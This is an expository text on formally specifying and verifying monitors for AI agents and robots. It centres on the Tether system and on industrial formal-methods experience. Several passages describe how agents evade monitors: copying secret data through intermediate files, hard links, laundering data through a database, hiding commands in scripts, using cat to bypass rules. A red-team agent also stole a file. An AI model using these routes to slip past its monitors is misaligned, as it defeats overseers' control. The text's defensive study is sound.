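A tool may also break its contract. After an update by its supplier, a calendar tool that is supposed to be read-only might start placing a provisional booking whenever someone checks for a free hour. Adding another variable to the specification wouldn't help, because it already has one for bookings but now misdescribes how the tool changes it. The late-settling transfer was a similar breach by the bank. Soteria's proofs assume that tools keep such contracts.

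Some harms do not correspond to any variable in the formal state. For example, an agent might email an employee the news that they have been passed over for promotion. The address is right, the employee is entitled to the news, and the agent sends the message only once, but the wording is cruel. Every value in the state is true and permitted, and adding more facts about files, recipients or amounts would not distinguish this email from a kind one.

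### Running a command in a disposable copy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, make the most direct attempt so far to deal with hidden effects. Most of them work at Google DeepMind or Google. Their system doesn't try to predict from a command's text what the command will do. It runs the command where it can still throw the consequences away:

1. Tether lays a temporary layer over the computer's file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
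2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network.
3. A component called Isolate translates these calls into a sequence of abstract actions.
4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy and updates its state.
5. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

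Network requests need different treatment, because a program often can't continue without the reply. A local proxy holds each outgoing request while the monitor checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can still discard the command's file changes but can't recall a request the proxy has already forwarded.

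There are 11 abstract actions. Six concern files (read, write, create, delete, copy and concatenate), four concern the network (send, receive, upload and download), and the last is gaining administrator rights. Thousands of programs can copy a file, but they all produce the same abstract action, so the policy doesn't have to list them.

The monitor's state contains a label for each file and network host. Confidentiality labels run from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and a separate label records whether the data is trusted. The agent's context, meaning what the language model has seen so far, has a label too. Write $\sigma(r)$ for the label of a file $r$, $T$ for the label of the context, and $\sqcup$ for the higher of two labels. Leaving out some details about folders, three of the update rules are

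$$\mathit{read}(r):\quad T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r)$$

$$\mathit{write}(r):\quad \sigma'(r) = \sigma(r) \sqcup T$$

$$\mathit{copy}(s,d):\quad \sigma'(d) = \sigma(s)$$

Anything the agent reads raises the label of its context, and that label then applies to everything it writes. Copying a file passes its label directly to the copy, because the content never enters the language model's context.

In Sistla and colleagues' main example, `servers.csv` holds a company's inventory and is sensitive, while `report.txt` is public. The agent may upload reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. In simplified form, the rule permits an upload only if the file is public.

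| Step | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload `report.txt` to GitHub | public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | becomes sensitive | allow |
| Upload the report again | upload `report.txt` to GitHub | sensitive | deny |

The two upload commands are identical, and only the label has changed. The agent gains nothing by first copying the inventory to a temporary file, because each copy keeps the label.

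Dogwood can also deny the second upload, but it stores past events instead of labels, so each rule has to reconstruct where the file came from. A rule for a direct copy misses a copy through one intermediate file, and a rule for that misses a copy through two. If there are $m$ kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to $k$ copies takes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. With three kinds and chains of up to four, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five still gets through. A broad rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent opened the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

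Labels can also block harmless actions. If the agent prints the inventory on its screen to check a figure, its context becomes sensitive. Under the fuller version of the policy, permission to upload depends on the context as well as the file, so the agent can no longer upload even a harmless report to an outside site. Its context never becomes public again. Sistla and colleagues left out actions that lower a label because their policy didn't need them. The caution is understandable, since nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model will use in its next message.

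### Erring towards refusal

System calls show that a program read `a.txt` and then wrote `b.txt`, but not whether any of the written data came from `a.txt`. No method can determine this exactly for every program, so Tether over-approximates by assuming that the data did flow. As long as Isolate has seen every relevant call, the label of `b.txt` may be too high but won't be too low, so mistakes lead to needless refusals instead of leaks.

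A common example is `grep -r`, which searches all the files in a folder for a word. It opens every file, including secret ones, even if it prints nothing from them, so Tether treats the secret files as read and blocks the command.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues use Lean to write the policies that Tether executes and to prove theorems about them. Some theorems hold for every policy, such as that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial and that a denied action doesn't change the labels. They also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy from their experiments. These hold for sequences of any length, whereas TLC's result for the payment agent covered three transfers. A language model searches for each proof or for a counterexample, and Lean checks what it finds.

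One invariant is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network change $T$, and the policy permits either only if the source is at most sensitive. For reading, the essential step is

$$T \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive} \;\land\; \sigma(r) \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive} \;\Rightarrow\; T \sqcup \sigma(r) \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive}$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "at most". If the context starts at or below "sensitive", no permitted step can raise it further. The full invariant also requires that labels follow the data, so that a copy of a secret file is itself secret.

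These theorems concern abstract actions. If Isolate misses a copy, the report stays marked public in the monitor's state and the inventory leaves the company, even though every theorem remains true. The translation from system calls to abstract actions therefore matters as much here as the refinement mapping did for the monitor's code.

The same weakness appears with databases. As printed, the experimental policy lets the agent load sensitive files into a local database labeled "internal". When the agent queries the database, the rows come back as internal data, which the policy lets it send to outside sites. The invariant about leaks still holds because it covers the data only until the data reaches the database. Sistla and colleagues know that Tether doesn't track data inside databases, and they offer a stricter policy that blocks connections to them.

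### Testing the translation

To look for flows that Isolate misses, Sistla and colleagues use fuzzing:

1. The test program generates a random plan for moving data between files, such as from the inventory to a temporary file and on to the report. The plan ends with an action that the policy restricts.
2. It translates the plan directly into abstract actions. The monitor processes them, which gives the correct decision and labels.
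3. It also turns each movement in the plan into a real command, picked at random from many possibilities. One is an ordinary copy, another is a chain of three programs that pass the data along, and a third is a kernel function that moves data without the usual reads and writes.
4. Isolate observes the real commands, and the test compares the monitor's decision and labels with the correct ones.

If the report's label comes out too low, Isolate has missed a flow. The test can find faults only in the mechanisms on the list, so the researchers also had an agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat Tether. The agent had ten tasks, such as sending a secret file to a fake server, and up to 15 rounds for each. At first, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because of hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. These results cover only actions that Tether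 claims to handle, because another language model discarded all other attempts.

### How well it worked

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In some runs an agent did only its assigned task, while in others it also pursued a harmful one, such as stealing data. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena.

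For comparison, the researchers ran Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command, here Claude Sonnet 5. The table combines both benchmarks:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

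Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it received only the command line. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. When its instructions included the policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether, the formal monitor, so Tether isn't better on every measure.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected system files, 7 from contact with hosts that the task description didn't mention, and 17 from commands like `grep -r`. Sistla and colleagues consider the first two kinds of refusal justified, since the task hadn't asked for such actions. But installing a program can change a protected file as a side effect, and a user who needs the program might disagree.

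The figures probably overstate Tether's performance somewhat. The researchers tuned the policy's rules on traces from the benchmarks, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar work. They also tested it by replaying old recordings, so we don't know how often an agent would still finish its task after a refusal.

Many recorded runs were out of scope. The researchers couldn't reproduce some, for example because a run needed an outside service they couldn't imitate. By their count, between a fifth and a third of runs required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a file the agent may edit is sabotage. An even larger group used databases or programs that keep running in the background. The stricter policy can stop those runs or ask the user, but it would also stop legitimate database work. Tether reveals many of the hidden effects in files and network traffic, but its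 model still doesn't cover much ordinary programming work.

### Giving the agent less to work with

Tether has to be complex because a shell can do almost anything. If the agent instead has a `CopyFile` tool with source and destination fields, the monitor can read the effect from the request. Sistla and colleagues show that without such a tool, a Dogwood rule has to match the text of the copying command, so an agent can get around it by using `cat` to write the same data into the report.

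AWS's Strands Box takes a middle course by supplying its own shell, which records the files each command reads and writes. It doesn't record this for other programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`. A few narrow tools are clearly better for an agent that handles refunds, but they would prevent a programming agent from running the project's own code, which it usually has to do.

Denying actions by default works well with narrow tools, because an action nobody thought of stays forbidden. It helps much less when one of the permitted actions is "run a Python script", which permits whatever the script does. Tether's experimental policy allows every abstract action that no rule restricts, including the copy in the example. But Tether blocks some ways of moving data that it can't trace, such as memory shared between programs. Blocking what the monitor can't observe seems a good principle even when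 the policy is otherwise permissive.

### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

A proof about an agent usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the property holds". Software can test the assumptions while the agent runs and stop it when one fails. This helps more if the test can come before the harm. A speed sensor on the blade can confirm that it has stopped before the latch opens, so if the system wrongly records the blade as off, the error causes a delay, not an injury. For the calendar tool, the monitor can compare the calendar before and after each call. The comparison detects an unwanted booking only after it is made, but the monitor can then stop the agent from making another. An irreversible action needs a test beforehand, or a limit low enough that the company can bear one undetected failure.

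Every such test relies on a further assumption, for example that the speed sensor works. The test is still useful if the sensor and the motor controller are unlikely to fail together. Asking the calendar tool whether it has changed anything would add little, because a fault in the tool could also make its answer wrong.

The mechanism for stopping an agent can also fail. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts how an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. When people recognised the problem, they tried to override the system, but an iceberg had cut the undersea telephone cable. An agent is safer if its permissions expire unless the monitor keeps renewing them, because a broken connection then stops it. The engineer also has to choose a safe state for the agent to stop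 in, since a robot carrying a patient shouldn't simply switch off.

Where the environment can always undo the controller's work, Wayne asks for resilience instead of stability:

$$\mathit{Stable} = \Diamond\Box\,\mathit{Safe} \qquad \mathit{Resilient} = \Box\Diamond\,\mathit{Safe}$$

$\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". A stable system eventually becomes safe and stays safe ($\Diamond\Box\,\text{safe}$), while a resilient one may leave the safe range but always returns to it ($\Box\Diamond\,\text{safe}$). Even resilience holds only if the environment allows the controller enough time to recover, and each such condition on the environment narrows the guarantee. Resilience is a reasonable goal for the number of servers a company keeps running, but not for keeping its inventory secret, because a leak can't be undone.

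### Harms that need judgement

For the cruel email, an engineer can add a variable `tone` and have a person or a language model set it. A model checker can then prove that no email goes out unless `tone` is "acceptable", but it can't prove that the value is right. For attacks that Tether can't recognise, Sistla and colleagues similarly suggest having a trusted classifier supply the abstract actions, which makes the guarantee depend on the classifier. A language model in this role may give inconsistent classifications, as Auto Mode did, and an attacker can give it instructions.

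People can judge an unusual case better than a monitor can, but only if they don't get too many. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but also flags 5% of harmless runs. It then raises about 50 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer who has just approved dozens of harmless requests may well approve the attack too. It seems best to reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo, and to select them with a formal rule, such as a limit on the amount of money or the number of recipients.

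### Programs, models and the world

Smith argued that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the false alarm at moonrise. Designers first form a model of the problem, which leaves out most of the world, and then write a specification and a program in terms of that model. A proof shows only that the program and the specification agree, which Smith prefers to call "relative consistency". The designers hadn't predicted that the moon would reflect their signals, so any specification they wrote would probably have left out the moon too.

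Smith argues that simulations have the same problem because engineers build them from the same model. Only use in the real setting tests whether the model fits, and that use has to allow for failures. A longer specification can't close the gap completely either. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator by contract. The buyer specifies temperature, volume and power, but probably forgets to require that it not throw objects across the room when the door opens. People who read a contract fill in such conditions from common sense. A similar omission allows the cruel email.

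Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts that requirements are the weak point but denies that the gap affects every system. A description can leave things out and still be exactly true. "My jacket is red" is no less true for not mentioning the pockets. If a program has to perform a mathematical calculation, its requirement is exact and needs no approximate model of anything. For other systems, engineers can state the condition openly:

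$$\mathit{HardwareFailed} \lor P$$

If the system satisfies this statement but $P$ turns out false, the hardware must have failed, and the company knows to call an engineer rather than a programmer. Ladkin treats human operators the same way, with a guarantee that holds if they follow their instructions. Someone must still establish whether they do. Ladkin also acknowledges that for a missile-warning system, it may be impossible to determine precisely whether the requirements match what people want.

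The disagreement is mostly about which requirements matter. Some requirements for an office agent come close to Ladkin's exact kind. "The monitor approves at most $5,000 of transfers" concerns numbers in the monitor's own records, so a proof can settle it if the hardware works. "The agent treats employees decently" is much more like Smith's refrigerator. A robot has fewer exact requirements, since nearly everything we want from it involves distances, weights and people, which it detects only through sensors.

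### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the model itself part of the safety argument. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Smith's objection still applies, because the proof doesn't show that the model matches the world, but people can inspect a written model for omissions such as the moon in Smith's example.

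Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the most substantial critiques. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the biological proposals would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds supports formally verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

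Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of the approach as a promise that failures will never happen. The specification can contain probabilities, so a proof may establish only that harm is sufficiently unlikely. This makes the goal more realistic, but the result still depends on the model. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to $\varepsilon$ in cases where the model is accurate, and the model is inaccurate with probability $\delta$. Then

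$$\Pr(\mathit{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the overall limit is about one in a hundred. The proof gives $\varepsilon$, but $\delta$ has to come from experience and experiments.

A model doesn't have to be detailed to be useful, as long as it errs on the safe side. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and another half second to brake evenly to a stop. People walk at up to 2 metres per second. In the second the robot takes to stop, it travels 0.75 metres and a person can come 2 metres closer. If it starts to stop whenever someone is within 2.75 metres, it will have stopped by the time they could touch. This holds whichever way people walk and doesn't depend on why they move. It fails if someone runs or the floor is wet, though the robot's sensors can detect some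 of those cases.

Such a bound is much harder to find for an office agent that writes to people. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. The crudest answer is to assume that any free text might hurt or manipulate the reader, but then a policy passes only if it restricts the agent to approved templates. That would suit delivery notices but rule out most of the writing that companies want agents for. World models therefore look promising for a robot in a controlled space and for an office agent's payments and files, but much less so for its conversations.

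### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid claims about the world in the first stage of their proof. They study robots and satellites whose decision-making program keeps explicit lists of beliefs and goals. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens:

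$$\Box\neg\mathit{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". The result shows that the agent doesn't knowingly choose something unsafe. This is often what people want to know when software replaces a human operator, whom they would also judge by the information available at the time.

In one example, a robot searches for a survivor in a collapsed building, represented as a grid of nine squares. Whenever the robot checks its sensors, the model checker tries both possible results, that a person is there and that no one is, rather than simulating rubble or cameras. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also verified that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every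 square.

Neither result implies that the robot finds the survivor. For that, the researchers add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person doesn't move.

A short logical proof then shows that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot isn't in. Another robot has to lift the rubble. The researchers can prove that once this second robot learns where the person is, it will either intend to free them or believe they are free. They can't prove that it will succeed, because the rubble may never clear.

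Smith had anticipated the objection that a specification confined to a system's internal actions may prove only that the system behaves the way it behaves. On its own, the first stage is open to that objection. The added assumptions connect it to the world, and because they are written down separately, engineers can test them while the robot runs. For instance, they could use a camera to check the robot's estimate of its position.

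The method doesn't transfer directly to an office agent, because a language model has no list of beliefs that a checker can read. But the monitor keeps explicit records, which can take the place of beliefs. In the payment specification, `MonitorSafe` is already a property of the monitor's choices given its records, while `CapHolds` is about outcomes. Verifying choices suits an office agent with clear permissions, but it can't supply missing information. For example, the storage monitor passes the test when it lets the agent delete the evidence, because its records contain nothing about the lawsuit.

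## What companies report about cost and benefit

It takes engineers time to specify a monitor, check its code and test its assumptions about the bank. Most of the published evidence about the benefits of this work comes from databases, storage services and one operating-system kernel. The reports on agent software are mostly from 2026 and contain much less evidence.

### Ten systems at Amazon

By 2014, seven teams at AWS had used TLA+ on ten large systems. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, TLA+ helped every time, either by revealing subtle bugs or by giving engineers enough confidence to make a risky optimisation. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same paper, lists six of the components, with specifications of 102 to 939 lines, not counting comments. Model checking found ten bugs in five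 of the components, and more in proposed repairs and optimisations. It found none in the sixth, a data structure for a lock manager, but missed a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

Learning and using TLA+ took little time. Engineers from beginners to the most senior got useful results within two to three weeks of starting, some of them working evenings and weekends. The engineer who had designed DynamoDB's replication learned the language and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, then found the data-loss bug with the 35-step trace. The engineer later judged that the specification had taken less time and was more reliable than the informal proofs. Another engineer spent a couple of weeks on two versions of a specification for a network algorithm in the storage service S3, and TLC found two bugs.

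One case allows a rough comparison with ordinary methods. An S3 algorithm contained a bug that had passed several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning it and writing a specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but when the engineer added it to the specification, TLC found another way for the bug to occur. A stronger repair passed. Knowing that the bug existed probably helped the engineer decide what to model, but nobody knew that the first repair was faulty.

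Specifications also remained useful after the first check. When AWS wanted to move DynamoDB data between data centres, the engineer added the feature to the existing specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in the feature's first design.

The AWS engineers report two limits. They say they don't know whether their code matches the verified design, and TLA+ didn't help them predict a slowdown that makes itself worse. In such a slowdown, a server pauses briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further. The system breaks no logical rule, but customers can't use the service. Agents that repeat a tool call after every timeout could cause the same problem.

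### Why later teams chose P

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2024) reports that as TLA+ spread beyond the first teams at AWS, many engineers struggled to become productive with it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than like a programming language. The figure of two to three weeks for learning TLA+ therefore probably describes the keenest learners. Brooker (2022) also recalls colleagues who doubted that anyone could make software correct, and others who hadn't yet had enough trouble with bugs to want help.

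Many teams now use P instead, because most Amazon developers already think of their services as state machines that exchange messages. The best-known project concerned S3's index, which finds stored objects. Previously, a program could save an object and then read an old version of it. AWS wanted every read to return the latest version, which required difficult changes to the index. The team modelled the new design in P and removed several bugs early in development. Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs the team found or how many hours the work took.

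A company can spread the cost of a specification over several uses. In 2023, AWS built PObserve, which uses trace validation to check logs from tests or live systems against P specifications. Engineers can therefore use the same specification to find design errors before anyone writes code and coding errors later. They can also use it to look for ways to make a system faster. By modeling the commit protocol in the database Aurora, engineers found that they could finish a distributed commit in 1.5 network round trips instead of two, without weakening any safety property. Managers may find that kind of improvement easier to appreciate than the prevention of an outage.

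Brooker and Desai still list serious obstacles. The tools are hard to learn, need specialist knowledge and often remain academic, and universities rarely teach even the basics. They expected language models to help write specifications.

### A database seen from outside

*Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) presents a specification of Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database that keeps copies of its data in several parts of the world. The specification is small because it describes only what a customer can observe when reading and writing, and leaves out how the database works inside. It has 390 lines and took two person-months. The model checker TLC checked 10 liveness and 14 safety properties, exhaustively for up to six log entries and by random sampling for longer runs.

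The work exposed an error in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft had promised that under a setting called "consistent prefix" a customer would never see writes out of order. Suppose there are five copies of the data. The first write reaches copies 1, 2 and 3, and the second reaches 1, 4 and 5. A customer who reads from copy 5 and then from copy 2 sees the new value and then the old one. Microsoft rewrote the passage. Hackett and colleagues also questioned a list of guarantees for different regions, most of which looked redundant. Microsoft confirmed their reasoning for single reads and writes but kept the list, because it also covers transactions, which the specification leaves out.

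Hackett and colleagues also used the specification to explain an outage that had affected thousands of Azure subscriptions over 28 days. One server saved a task in Cosmos DB and told a second server to carry it out, but the second server couldn't find the task. Microsoft had originally attributed the failure to a change of region that altered the delays. The researchers found that the design was already wrong because the servers didn't share a session token, a small record of what the first server has written. Without that token, the database doesn't guarantee that the second server will see the first server's write. When the researchers added the token to the model, the counterexample disappeared.

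This doesn't show that a specification would have prevented the outage, since someone would have had to model the two servers beforehand. But the lesson applies directly to payment monitors. If a monitor runs on two servers and keeps its list of transfers in such a database, one server can permit a $4,000 transfer while the other still reads a total of zero and permits another $4,000. Cosmos DB can also complete a write after the write has appeared to fail in the customer's program, much like the late settlement that defeated Rule 3.

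Hackett and colleagues did not test the 390-line specification against Microsoft's code. They considered trace validation impractical for so large a system and relied on Rowe, who works on the database, to find mistakes. One of Rowe's corrections changed how the specification treats every write, but the team needed only two to three days to revise and recheck it.

### The cost of a full proof

The seL4 kernel gives an idea of the upper end. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do with memory and hardware. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires. The code is about 8,700 lines of C, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026).

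Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. Nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries, so Klein and colleagues estimated that another team could build and prove a similar kernel in eight person-years. People still quote a total of about 25 person-years, but someone on the seL4 mailing list called that an older figure and recommended the 2014 paper.

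Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered 144 more. Most were simple slips, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, though many defects found during the project could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. An earlier stage of the proof had already exposed the deeper design errors.

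| Project | Size | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | about two weeks | 2 bugs |
| DynamoDB replication | 939 lines of TLA+ | about two weeks, including learning TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| Cosmos DB | 390 lines of TLA+ | 2 person-months | 2 documentation problems and the cause of an outage |
| seL4 correctness proof | 8,700 lines of C | 20.5 person-years | 144 defects in the C code, besides design errors |

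The first three projects checked a design. Only the seL4 project covered the code, and its proof took about 120 times as long as the Cosmos DB specification. Projects at MongoDB and for Microsoft's ledger used testing to compare a specification with code, which took from four weeks to about two months, while the proofs in IronFleet took 3.7 person-years.

For agents, the effort of changing seL4 is at least as relevant as the effort of building it. Verification time depended more on how many of the proofs' assumptions a change affected than on its length. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and less than a quarter of a person-month to verify. Adding a single-use permission for answering a message changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because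 the old proofs relied throughout on assumptions about how the kernel creates and deletes permissions.

Language models have since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The journalist Tom Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs run to 180 million lines. These properties are narrower than seL4's full correctness, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. The method also covers only code that does one thing at a time, as Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out, whereas a payment monitor has to handle requests, replies and crashes in any order. Still, a proof the size of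 seL4's should no longer take 20 person-years.

### Abandoned proofs and outdated specifications

Most of these reports come from people who introduced the method at their own company and succeeded. A team that gave up after a month has little reason to write about it, so failures are surely underreported.

A few abandoned or incomplete projects are on record. Klein and colleagues mention a project to prove the correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. The project's researchers abandoned that proof and instead demonstrated some of their techniques on a small, idealised program. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a kernel and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. MongoDB gave up its first attempt at trace checking after ten weeks.

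Other specifications are still kept but no longer match their programs. The developers of etcd, a widely used data store, keep a TLA+ model next to their Raft code, and Antithesis found the model out of date in November 2026. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports gaps between model and code in many industrial projects, including MongoDB, etcd and Cosmos DB. In the coordination service ZooKeeper, for instance, the code carries out one step of the protocol as several operations that can overlap with others. If a specification treats those operations as one step, model checking can't find a bug in how they overlap. The payment specification hid an error in the same way when the monitor checked and recorded a transfer in one step.

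Slides from Amazon Web Services (2023) report that a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, but the count doesn't show how many are still in use, because such a search also finds models that nobody has opened for years. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* reports that Intel used the language on its processors and then found no errors of certain kinds in the finished chips. The account stops in 2014 because its author had no later information, so Intel may since have made the method routine or dropped it.

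The successful projects also had unusually skilled people. Kuppe, the head developer of TLC, took part in both Microsoft projects. At seL4, one experienced engineer verified the most important optimisation in seven months of part-time work. A company without such a person can expect slower progress, and one that loses its only specialist may find that nobody else is willing to change the specification.

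The benefits of a specification are hard to measure because a company would need to know which bugs would have reached customers without it and what they would have cost. None of the reports compares similar teams with and without the method. There is strong evidence that specifications find bugs that reviews and tests have missed, but the claim that they save money overall rests mostly on the judgement of people who like the method.

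### Formalising agent software

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted about using Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that appear only when events happen in certain orders. The number of pull requests doesn't measure how serious the bugs were or whether ordinary tests would have found them.

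Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, replied within days. They accept that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find more, but they object that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. When a language model translates a program into Lean or TLA+, the result is an interpretation that may leave out an error path, and the proofs about the Lean version will still succeed. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is sound, and any monitor has the same refinement problem.

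A translation into formal language can pass its checks and still be wrong. The SysMoBench paper reports that Claude, when asked for a specification of etcd's Raft code, produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. On that benchmark, leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another test, a tool had to formalise the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The tool declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became vacuously provable. A model of a payment monitor could fail in the same way if it assumed, for example, that no transfer ever times out.

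Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, responded to the same post with a different warning, that TLA+ can't state some rules directly. Some of these rules compare two runs of a system, such as a company's requirement that two customers with identical orders get the same decision whatever their nationality. No single run can violate this rule, so the engineer has to put two copies of the system into one specification and compare them. TLA+'s ordinary checks also don't cover statistical requirements, such as a response time that 95% of requests must meet.

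Antithesis has since shown how to answer part of Tolmach and Klaus's objection. It used Claude Fable 5.2 to write TLA+ models of two Raft libraries that companies run in production, etcd's and HashiCorp's. People chose the features to include and the scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real code and attempting proofs, fixing bugs in the code and gaps in the models. By the end, the team had proved Raft's main safety properties for both models, and every test run of each library's code conformed to its model. The evidence that the code matches the models still comes from tests, and Antithesis sells testing. But these results are much better evidence than a model that nobody has compared with the program.

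Other developers have packaged Cherny's approach. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a free add-on for several coding agents, has the agent build a model of selected code, trace each counterexample back to source lines and try to reproduce the bug. To address vacuous properties, it tests each property against deliberate mistakes. To address outdated specifications, it rechecks old models when the source changes. Its page shows about 2,500 downloads a month, which indicates interest but doesn't show how well the tool works.

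### How far the reports apply to agents

A consensus protocol like Raft is a nearly ideal subject for a specification because it is small, its rules hardly change, and a mistake can corrupt data for years. An agent that handles refunds, however, may get a new tool and a new returns policy in the same week. Keeping its specification up to date could then take more effort than writing it.

A rough calculation makes the difference plain. Let $c$ be the days needed to write a specification, $n$ the number of relevant changes a year and $u$ the days of upkeep per change. Let $p$ be the chance each year that the specification prevents a serious failure, and $L$ the cost of that failure in working days. Over $T$ years, the specification pays for itself if

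$$T\,p\,L > c + T\,n\,u$$

Suppose a specification of the payment monitor takes 15 days to write and changes four times a year, with two days of work per change. Over three years it takes 39 days. A specification of the agent's whole refund procedure might take only five days to write, but with one change a week and a day of work per change, it would take 161 days over the same period. If mistakes in the procedure also do less harm than mistakes in the monitor, the case for the second specification is weak. These numbers are invented, but for most agents the number of changes, $n$, is likely to determine whether a specification is worth writing.

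An engineer can reduce $n$ by specifying kinds of tool calls instead of individual tools. The payment specification can describe a call that reserves money and settles later, without naming the bank's tool. The engineer can then reuse it for a second bank's tool after checking that the tool behaves the same way. A tool that sends several transfers in one call is different, because the monitor has to decide whether to permit all of them, some or none. As with the single-use permission in seL4, a small addition like this can require many other changes. Raising the cap from $5,000 to $8,000 only changes a constant, though the engineer should run TLC again with enough transfers to exceed the new cap.

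A company also can't avoid the work by copying somebody else's specification. Raft has had a published specification for years, yet Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested, including violations of the protocol's main safety rule. A company would still have to check its own monitor against a borrowed specification, just as the Raft developers should have checked their implementations.

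### Which parts repay a specification

The parts of an agent that record money, permissions and unfinished work are the most like the systems at AWS and Microsoft. A company should write and maintain a specification for a part if its behavior depends on earlier events, several things can happen to it at once, its mistakes are hard to undo, and it changes less often than the tools and prompts around it. The first two properties make tests unreliable, as the 35-step bug in DynamoDB showed. Mistakes that are hard to undo make $L$ large, and infrequent changes keep the specification's upkeep low.

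| Part of the agent | Maintain a specification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Yes | Requests can arrive before earlier ones settle |
| Approvals | Yes | Two calls can use the same approval at once |
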